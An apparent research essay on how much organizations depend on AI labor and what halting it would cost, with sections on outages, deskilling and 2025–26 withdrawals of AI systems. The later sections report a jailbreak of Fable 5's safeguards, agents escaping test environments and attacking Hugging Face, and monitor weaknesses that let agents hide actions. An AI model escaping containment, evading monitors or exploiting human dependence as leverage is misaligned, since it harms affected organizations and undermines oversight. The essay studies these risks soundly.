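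In software, where researchers can observe the work itself, the estimated loss depends heavily on what they count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

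If removing AI simply undid these gains, commits would fall by 64%, projects by 33% and releases by 23%. Commits would fall almost three times as much as releases because people still have to decide what to build, test it and get it ready for users. Commits have also become a less useful measure as they have multiplied. Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion in about four months of 2026, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, but the amount of useful software did not double.

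AI companies report the heaviest reliance on AI, including in research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate who was leading the research. If Claude stopped, engineers would write some of the code themselves and decide that much of the rest wasn't worth writing. It is harder to say how much of the research would continue. A company might slow down badly for a few months if its researchers still chose the questions, but they might not know where to restart if they no longer followed the work.

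### What outages and bans have cost

Thousands of people reported problems when Claude went down on February 24, 2026, and one startup founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. He hadn't measured the drop, and researchers who have measured the effects of interruptions have found much smaller losses, though mostly in narrow kinds of work.

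Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, which let researchers compare similar workers with and without it. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Relative to developers in the other two countries, Italians contributed 6.4% less code during the ban, measured by new projects, commits and requests to merge changes. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

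An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began, and found no significant overall effect. The literature review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that in the study's data on 36,000 users, less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short, because software moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. That seems right, so even a four-week ban may not reveal all of the loss.

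The Italian figures probably also understate how much would be lost if AI labor stopped today. The ban covered only ChatGPT, so developers could switch to another AI tool or get around the block, although Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it made little difference. More importantly, ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions and wrote short pieces of code, while the autonomous agents that Demirer and colleagues studied do far more of the work.

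More recent evidence comes from traders who run automated programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when traders release new programs and when existing ones trade. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared these records with a registry of 5,868 service incidents at 30 AI and computing providers. When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level that day and 66% two days later. It then seemed to rebound, which suggests that traders had delayed some releases rather than canceled them. Over four days, there were about 15% fewer releases than usual, with an uncertainty range from a loss of about 31% to almost none.

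Programs that were already running carried on as before. Across outages at all the AI providers, successful arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, stayed at 99% of their normal level. The traders needed AI to write programs but not to run them. The same traders' releases of other kinds of program didn't clearly fall, so a general slowdown is a less likely explanation.

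Wu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its results are mixed. On a second blockchain, Base, traders created about a quarter fewer new programs during OpenAI outages, but a broader measure covering outages at all providers showed no drop. The blockchain also doesn't record which AI tools traders use, so some may have switched to another provider unnoticed.

Even so, the difference between writing software and running a service matters for leverage. Software written by an AI is still there after the AI stops, while work such as answering calls or scheduling ambulances stops immediately. Two companies could therefore spend the same amount on AI labor and lose very different amounts in the first week of a halt. A company that relied on AI to write software would lose more as bugs went unfixed and new products failed to appear, so multiplying Wu's eight-hour result would not give the loss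 from a year-long halt.

People can also keep some of what they learned from an AI after it stops working. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it for several months kept much of their faster pace, so they depended on it less than the gain from AI would suggest. This is encouraging for jobs in which people see the AI's answers and still give their own, but it is little evidence about work that people have handed over entirely.

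Activity can also fall during an outage without any loss of output. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages in 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research. The drop is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT, but trading less for a few hours doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer.

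Researchers can measure dependence by taking AI away from some workers at random. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried this with programmers. In its 2025 experiment, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that a follow-up ran into trouble because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026) is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants follow the experiment's rules.

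The people who would lose the most are probably the most likely to refuse to take part. If so, experiments on those who remain will understate the loss. But a refusal doesn't show how large the loss would be. The developers in the first experiment were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. A company that feels unable to stop using its AI may also be wrong, although the feeling alone could keep it from carrying out a threat to stop using it.

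In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. They worked overtime, settled for rougher writing and gave up on some tasks, although a few asked other people for help and found it better than the AI's. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

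The study didn't measure output, and the researchers deliberately chose people who relied heavily on AI. The participants also knew they could use AI again on the fifth day. One of them had been putting work off and said she should start on it now that the study was over. If AI labor stopped indefinitely, people would have to do that work without AI or leave it undone.

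## Why lost human capacity is slow to rebuild

Most participants in the Korean diary study could presumably manage four days without AI because they had done similar work before using it. The student who had never finished a coding assignment without ChatGPT had no earlier routine to return to. People who stop using AI lose its gains, but if they have also lost capacity, they are worse off than before they started using it until they rebuild that capacity.

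Lost human capacity changes the terms of a company's deal with an AI. Suppose two companies each made 100 units a month before AI and make 125 with it. The first has kept its staff and skills and could still make 100 if the AI's work halted. The second has let them go and could make only 40. If the AI gets nothing during a halt, and the company and the AI split the gain from a deal equally, the first company gets 112.5 of the 125 units. The second gets 82.5, which is less than it made before using AI.

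The company wouldn't have to accept such a small share if it could rebuild quickly. A party that can leave for good won't accept less than it would get by leaving, and the longer it takes to rebuild, the less it would get. In the table, output recovers steadily from 40 to 100 after the company permanently shuts down the AI, and the company compares five-year averages.

| Time to rebuild | Average monthly output after permanent shutdown | Company's share of the deal |
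|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97 | 97 |
| 2 years | 88 | 88 |
| 5 years | 70 | 82.5 |

Once rebuilding takes more than about three years, further delay doesn't change the share, because the company would rather take the 82.5. These numbers are made up and exclude the cost of hiring and training.

Capacity tends to disappear in stages. People stop practicing a task, their employer needs fewer of them and then stops training newcomers, and eventually nobody updates the instructions for doing the work by hand. Skills, staffing, training and instructions each take a different amount of time to restore.

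### Skills that people stop practicing

The most discussed evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that introduced an AI tool to spot adenomas in late 2021. The centers used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

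In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, thought a heavier workload, rather than AI, could explain the doctors' apparent loss of skill (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors' detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

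Even with the tool switched on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the tool should have made up for it, so the drop probably also reflects changes in the patients or working conditions. However, doctors who rely on a tool may also look less carefully while it is running.

A Norwegian trial comes closer to showing what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped. In the Polish study, which Mori also worked on, the doctors were still using AI on other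 days when their unaided work was measured, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the tool is gone.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but limited. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it.

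Experienced people who keep doing a task alongside AI therefore seem to lose little skill, or to recover it within months. This may not hold for people who stop doing the task, because the Norwegian doctors still examined every patient themselves and the AI only drew boxes around possible polyps. Direct evidence is also scarce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of clinicians losing skills after using AI and found only the Polish one.

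### Staff who leave and newcomers who never start

An employer has less reason to keep people whose work AI now does. If one company lets them go and changes its mind a few months later, it can try to hire them back or hire similar people from elsewhere. That might take weeks or months, as long as other companies still employ people in the same trade. If a whole industry had let these workers go, every company would be recruiting at once from a group that shrinks each year as people retire or settle into other jobs.

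A profession can go without newcomers for a long time before anyone notices a shortage. If careers last 40 years and hiring stops for ten, about three-quarters of the workforce remains. But nobody has less than ten years' experience, and the profession is missing the people who would normally replace its oldest workers. When hiring resumes, a new worker will still need five years to gain five years' experience, however much employers pay.

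Fewer young people seem to be starting careers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general, which is consistent with employers keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

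Remote work, rather than AI, might explain why employers have hired fewer beginners. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. If remote work is responsible, the gap need not widen as AI improves. Either way, there will be fewer experienced people to fall back on in ten years.

Colonoscopy also illustrates how long training can take. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study which estimated that trainees needed 325 examinations to reach adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. At 25 a month, a trainee would need 13 months to do 325 and almost 22 months to do 539. These trainees were already qualified doctors, and they needed experienced colleagues to supervise them.

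### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The newcomers who do find jobs may learn less if AI does the difficult parts for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two short programming tasks that required a software library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

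According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills a company would need most if it had to take over software an AI had written.

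The averages combine developers who used the assistant in very different ways. Four who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions learned far more, scoring 65%, and took about 13% longer, at 22 minutes. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have scored higher anyway.

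Larger experiments found similar but smaller effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with fraction problems. In the better controlled one, with 585 participants, some people had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it for the last three. They solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who worked without AI throughout. Participants who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who requested AI help did worse after losing it, but that the amount of reasoning they had done themselves mattered more than how often they asked.

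Other studies have found no loss. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem, some with AI and some without, and then to answer follow-up questions unaided. People who had used AI did no worse on the follow-up, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among heavy users of AI, only those who also put sustained effort into the task scored much better on the follow-up.

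The design of an AI tool may also help preserve people's skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI use lowered students' later performance without AI, while an AI tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided this harm.

These results suggest that using AI doesn't always stop people from learning. They give more reason to worry about jobs in which beginners are expected to accept finished work from an AI and move on. But Liu and colleagues studied sessions of about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin studied sessions of about an hour, so neither experiment shows what years of such work would do.

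### Instructions that nobody can follow

People also need to know how the work is organized. A hospital that hands its drug ordering to AI may keep its old paper forms while its suppliers, doses and wards change. After three years the forms would be out of date, and staff who can still give the drugs might not know which ones to order.

In software, the record of how a system works is largely the code itself, so human understanding of the system depends on people having read the code. If AI doubles a company's commits and its engineers spend the same total time on review, each commit gets half as much of their attention. Having another AI review the code may catch more errors, but it doesn't help the engineers understand the system.

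Suppose a company had to take over a million lines of code that no employee had read, and an engineer could study 200 lines an hour. The reading would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one engineer and three months for ten. Unlike training, this work goes faster with more people, provided the company can find them.

Rebuilding is slowest when one step has to wait for another. Newcomers need experienced people to teach them, and the teachers need to know how the work is now done. Suppose it takes six months to reconstruct the procedures, a year to prepare instructors and two years to train newcomers. A company that still has its manuals and instructors can finish in two years, but one that has lost both needs three and a half.

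### What preparation bought in 1981

Employers have had to replace a skilled workforce suddenly before. On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired the more than 11,000 who stayed out.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had prepared for a strike. At first it had airlines cut their peak flights at the busiest airports by about half. It staffed the control rooms with supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike, and military controllers. Airlines were soon flying most of their usual schedule, and in October the union lost its legal right to represent the controllers.

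After the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA expected to return to normal staffing in about two years, but it took closer to ten. The delay was partly the government's choice, because it refused to rehire thousands of experienced controllers. After a halt in AI labor, people who were short of staff would be tempted to switch the AI back on, much as the government could have rehired the strikers.

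Because the FAA had prepared, the government could bear to refuse the union's demands even though it could not replace the strikers quickly. A reduced service that starts on the first day can therefore strengthen a bargaining position more than a plan for full recovery. A company needs only enough fallback capacity to keep the essential work going, rather than to match everything AI does, and it needs to decide in advance what to drop.

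The FAA also had supervisors who could take over because they had generally worked as controllers themselves. Companies using AI may lack such a reserve. A company that stops hiring beginners will eventually promote managers who have only directed AI agents and won't be able to step in.

### Keeping people able to take over

Maintaining a human fallback takes regular practice and up-to-date instructions, but people don't have to preserve every old skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone. For example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars have GPS. The paper's concern is whether people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. For bargaining leverage, what matters is how soon people would need the skill if AI labor stopped. On the first day, a hospital would need someone who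 can calculate drug doses, but it could wait months for someone to redesign its staff schedule.

A company loses little output by practicing without AI while its people still have the skill. The company that can make 100 units a month without AI, and 125 with it, would lose about 1.2 units a month by working without AI on one of its 21 working days. The company that could make only 40 without AI would lose about 4. Drills therefore reduce output more the longer a company puts them off, and the first drill is likely to reduce it the most.

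The amount of practice needed to keep a skill is less clear. The Polish centers still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after they introduced the tool. If the drop in detection was a real loss of skill, frequent practice did not prevent it. But the drop may have come from workload, in which case the study offers little evidence for or against drills.

Drills also need some supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter instructions, about 25% still did. A company that asks its staff to work without AI for a day may therefore test very little unless it switches the AI off.

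Procedures need the same kind of test. Someone who doesn't normally do the work should try to complete it from the written instructions alone, because an expert will fill in missing steps without noticing. Each failed attempt shows the company what to fix while the AI is still available to correct the mistake.

The largest cost is usually paying staff who spend most of their time waiting for a halt, and they may get bored and leave. Companies can reduce this cost by giving them other work that keeps the skill in use, such as redoing a sample of the AI's tasks to check its output. Beginners could do some of this as training. Reading and approving the AI's answers would be quicker, but it wouldn't give them the same practice.

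### Why competing companies keep too little in reserve

Even a company that understands the risk may decide not to maintain fallback capacity. Suppose the company whose output would fall from 100 units a month to 40, and take two years to recover, thinks there is a 2% chance each year that its AI labor will stop permanently. A stop would mean losing 720 units compared with its output before AI, so the expected loss is 14.4 units a year. If maintaining fallback capacity takes 5 units a month, or 60 a year, the company does better on average without it.

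When a payments company stops working, shops can't sell and employees don't get their wages. If everyone else lost four times as much as the company, the total loss would be 3,600 units, and the expected loss 72 a year. Spending 60 to prevent it would be worthwhile for society, but the company would pay the full amount and get only a fifth of the benefit.

Competition makes it harder for companies to keep human workers in reserve voluntarily. A company that does so has higher costs as long as AI labor is running normally, and its rivals can use their savings to cut prices. Customers can rarely tell which supplier would cope better in an emergency, so they have little reason to pay more for one that would. Training is especially easy to cut because competitors can hire people once they are useful, without paying for the years it took to train them.

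A company may also expect to borrow staff from another company if its AI system fails. This works if its rivals are still running, but companies that rely on the same AI provider would all be looking for the same people at the same time.

Better bargaining terms with AI don't give most companies a reason to pay for keeping human staff either. A company that buys AI labor from a developer usually has no deal of its own with the model. If it keeps its claims staff or programmers, it makes a general halt to AI labor slightly less costly and the threat of one slightly more credible, but the developer or government that negotiates with the AI gets that advantage. One company's reserve staff is also too small to change the outcome of such a negotiation, so each company can reasonably leave the expense to the others.

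## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Companies and governments withdrew several AI systems in 2025 and 2026, so there is some evidence on how disruptive withdrawal is and whether people go through with it. No AI was bargaining in any of these cases, which arose from disputes between people or from a developer's worries about its own models. They can show how an organization copes when it gives up a system it has come to use, but not whether an AI would exploit the difficulty.

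The US Defense Department's removal of Claude is the most informative case about the burden of withdrawing an AI system. The department had built the model into important work, and went to war the day after receiving the order to stop using it.

### The Pentagon gives up Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. Staff used it to search large datasets, write software and help plan operations, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Maven, a platform that the defense company Palantir runs for the Pentagon, also used Claude. Analysts organized satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data to Claude and other models to identify possible military targets.

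The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination on March 3.

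Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic immediately, but the government gave itself six months to phase out Claude. In the same post, quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, he wrote that Anthropic would continue to provide its services to the department. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in its operations there.

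A phase-out is much less disruptive than a halt because people can move one task at a time while the old system does the rest, and can learn the new system before they need it. The Pentagon therefore probably lost much less than it would have if Claude had stopped working on February 27. Even so, both sides wanted to soften the change. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described talks about a "smooth transition" in case the two sides reached no agreement.

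Within days, ten companies in the portfolio of the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing Claude with another service for defense work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Losing their large defense contracts would have cost them far more than changing models.

The Pentagon's users were less willing to give up Claude. The official forecast was minimal disruption, and a department memo allowed for exemptions. But staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

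Part of the delay came from doubt that the ban would last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the phase-out, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Contractors were also considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. This was sensible for each of them, since a settlement would make switching pointless. But if everyone waits, most of the work will still be undone at the deadline, and the withdrawal will be harder than it needed to be.

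### What the switch cost

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months and that he expected productivity to fall. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others would lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data, because the agents wouldn't carry over to another company's model.

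Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven with another model and rebuild parts of the software around the new model. It had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Ethereum traders could leave their existing programs running when AI services failed, but Maven needed an AI model to do part of its work every time someone used it.

Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May 1, nine weeks after Trump's order, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Moving the work took months longer than signing up these suppliers.

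On September 10, about two weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters at a defense conference that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the transition had "been great." He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

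Michael was defending his own department's policy, and the people who complained in the spring had put months of work into Claude. Both accounts may also have been accurate when they were given, because AI companies released better models between March and September, and a replacement that disappointed users at first could have become good enough later.

On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The withdrawal had taken just over seven months, which was more than five weeks longer than planned but much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had mentioned. He was describing the replacement of a whole system, and changing only the model inside one may need less certification. The Pentagon also had a strong reason to hurry its approvals.

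How long Claude stayed in Maven is unclear. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago." MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, the department was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran. Several of those sources described Claude as part of Maven. Palantir may have moved the main workflows while some users kept older ones. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play."

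An official who spoke to Vincent gave a larger estimate of what the military was missing, but it is poor evidence of the ban's effect. Using Claude at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, which couldn't connect to an email inbox or run agents. Putting Claude on that platform wouldn't have fixed those problems.

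Nobody has published a figure for the total cost, which is hard to separate from the benefits. Michael argued that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because another company's model might have overtaken it. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so part of what it spent replacing Claude also bought protection against the next failure.

### Why the Pentagon went through with it

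Reputation may have been part of the reason. In August, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation violated the First Amendment because it rested on "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon was negotiating with several other AI companies at the time. If Lin was right, the Pentagon accepted months of disruption partly to get better terms from its other suppliers.

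The government gives a different reason, that a supplier able to restrict how the military uses its software is itself a risk. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on September 25 and upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. MeriTalk reported that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling against the broader restrictions also stands.

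Neither the Pentagon's heavy use of Claude nor the war saved the contract. This gives some reason to doubt that users' dependence on an AI system would protect it, although the Pentagon could keep Claude running until its replacements were ready.

The decision still stood in late November, but Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials had supported Anthropic in a court filing the month before. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* notes that they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity.

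The ban may also be less complete than the October statement suggests. On November 20, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities," for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow, which does not rule out other uses.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States.

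The order restricted only some users, based on their nationality, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested the same tasks on other models, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do.

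The suspension probably did little harm to most customers. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few could have reorganized their work around it or laid anyone off. The order also didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so a company that had used Claude Opus 4.8 the week before could go back to it with the same prompts and work habits. Anthropic's account doesn't include figures for how many customers did this and how many went to a competitor.

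Older models were a poorer substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Organizations that went back to an older model therefore did weaker security work. Some American organizations that had used Mythos 5 were the first to regain access to their model, with government approval on June 26, two weeks after the order. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored that model the next day.

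Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so some customers will continue to lose a little of Fable 5's service long after the 19-day withdrawal.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant amount of computing power for its research. Some of this continued work already under way, so not all of it resulted from the suspension. But the episode suggests that a short halt can be useful to the side that loses less from it. The government lost little while Fable 5 was off, whereas Anthropic could not sell its newest model.

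A government order to switch off every Claude model after customers had used them for three years would be a much harder test.

### Developers pause their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' computer systems. These halts mainly affected models being trained or tested, so customers could keep using existing products.

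OpenAI began withdrawing AI systems in July, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It allowed a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

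For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued throughout.

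OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring, which continues now that the pause is over, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it covers.

One of the new rules makes small pauses routine. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Because pausing is the default, nobody has to argue for it while work piles up.

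The rule helps only if the monitoring works. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

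Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents that it disclosed on July 30. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that a mistake in another firm's test environment had given its models internet access. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the start of September that most of the training had resumed.

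The outside tests had no restart date at that point, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Anthropic had also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, onto security, reliability and privacy, sometimes to the detriment of research. These moves began in early April, months before the company disclosed the incidents, so the pause doesn't appear to have caused them.

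OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it also paused internal use of those models, so its researchers had to work without at least some of their best AI labor. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted both on October 1, with tighter limits on internet access.

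Comparing how much research OpenAI completed in those 11 days with how much it completes in an ordinary 11 days would give better evidence of dependence than most surveys do. The length of the pause alone is hard to interpret, because researchers could have used weaker models, written up old results or put off experiments until October, much as participants in the Korean diary study put off tasks until they had AI again.

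AI labor also helped end the September pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The company fixed these before it resumed training. Human testers might have found the same problems, but probably more slowly. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, it would be harder for the company to stop all its models at once, because doing so would also switch off part of its defenses.

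### GPT-4o comes back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many users protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers. Of the withdrawals in this section, this one is the weakest evidence about how much work is lost when an AI system is withdrawn, because users had a newer model the same day.

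OpenAI later explained that some users had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but tests don't measure those qualities well. Bringing GPT-4o back also cost OpenAI little, since it only had to keep running a model it already had.

The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time did not bring it back. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, that would be half a million people. Some of them protested again, but most users had spent six months getting used to something else. As at the Pentagon, the withdrawal was easier to complete once people had had time to switch.

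### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the costs because none of the organizations published a total.

| Case | Who decided | What replaced the system | How long it took | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | The president and the defense secretary | Models from other companies, and some manual work | About seven months | Yes, as of November 2026, with a request for a rehearing pending |
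| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government, through export controls | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Immediate, and Fable 5 was off for 19 days | No, the government lifted the controls |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Nothing for the halted training, though other AI work continued | Two weeks for the main training pause in the summer, 11 days in September | Yes, until OpenAI had tightened security |
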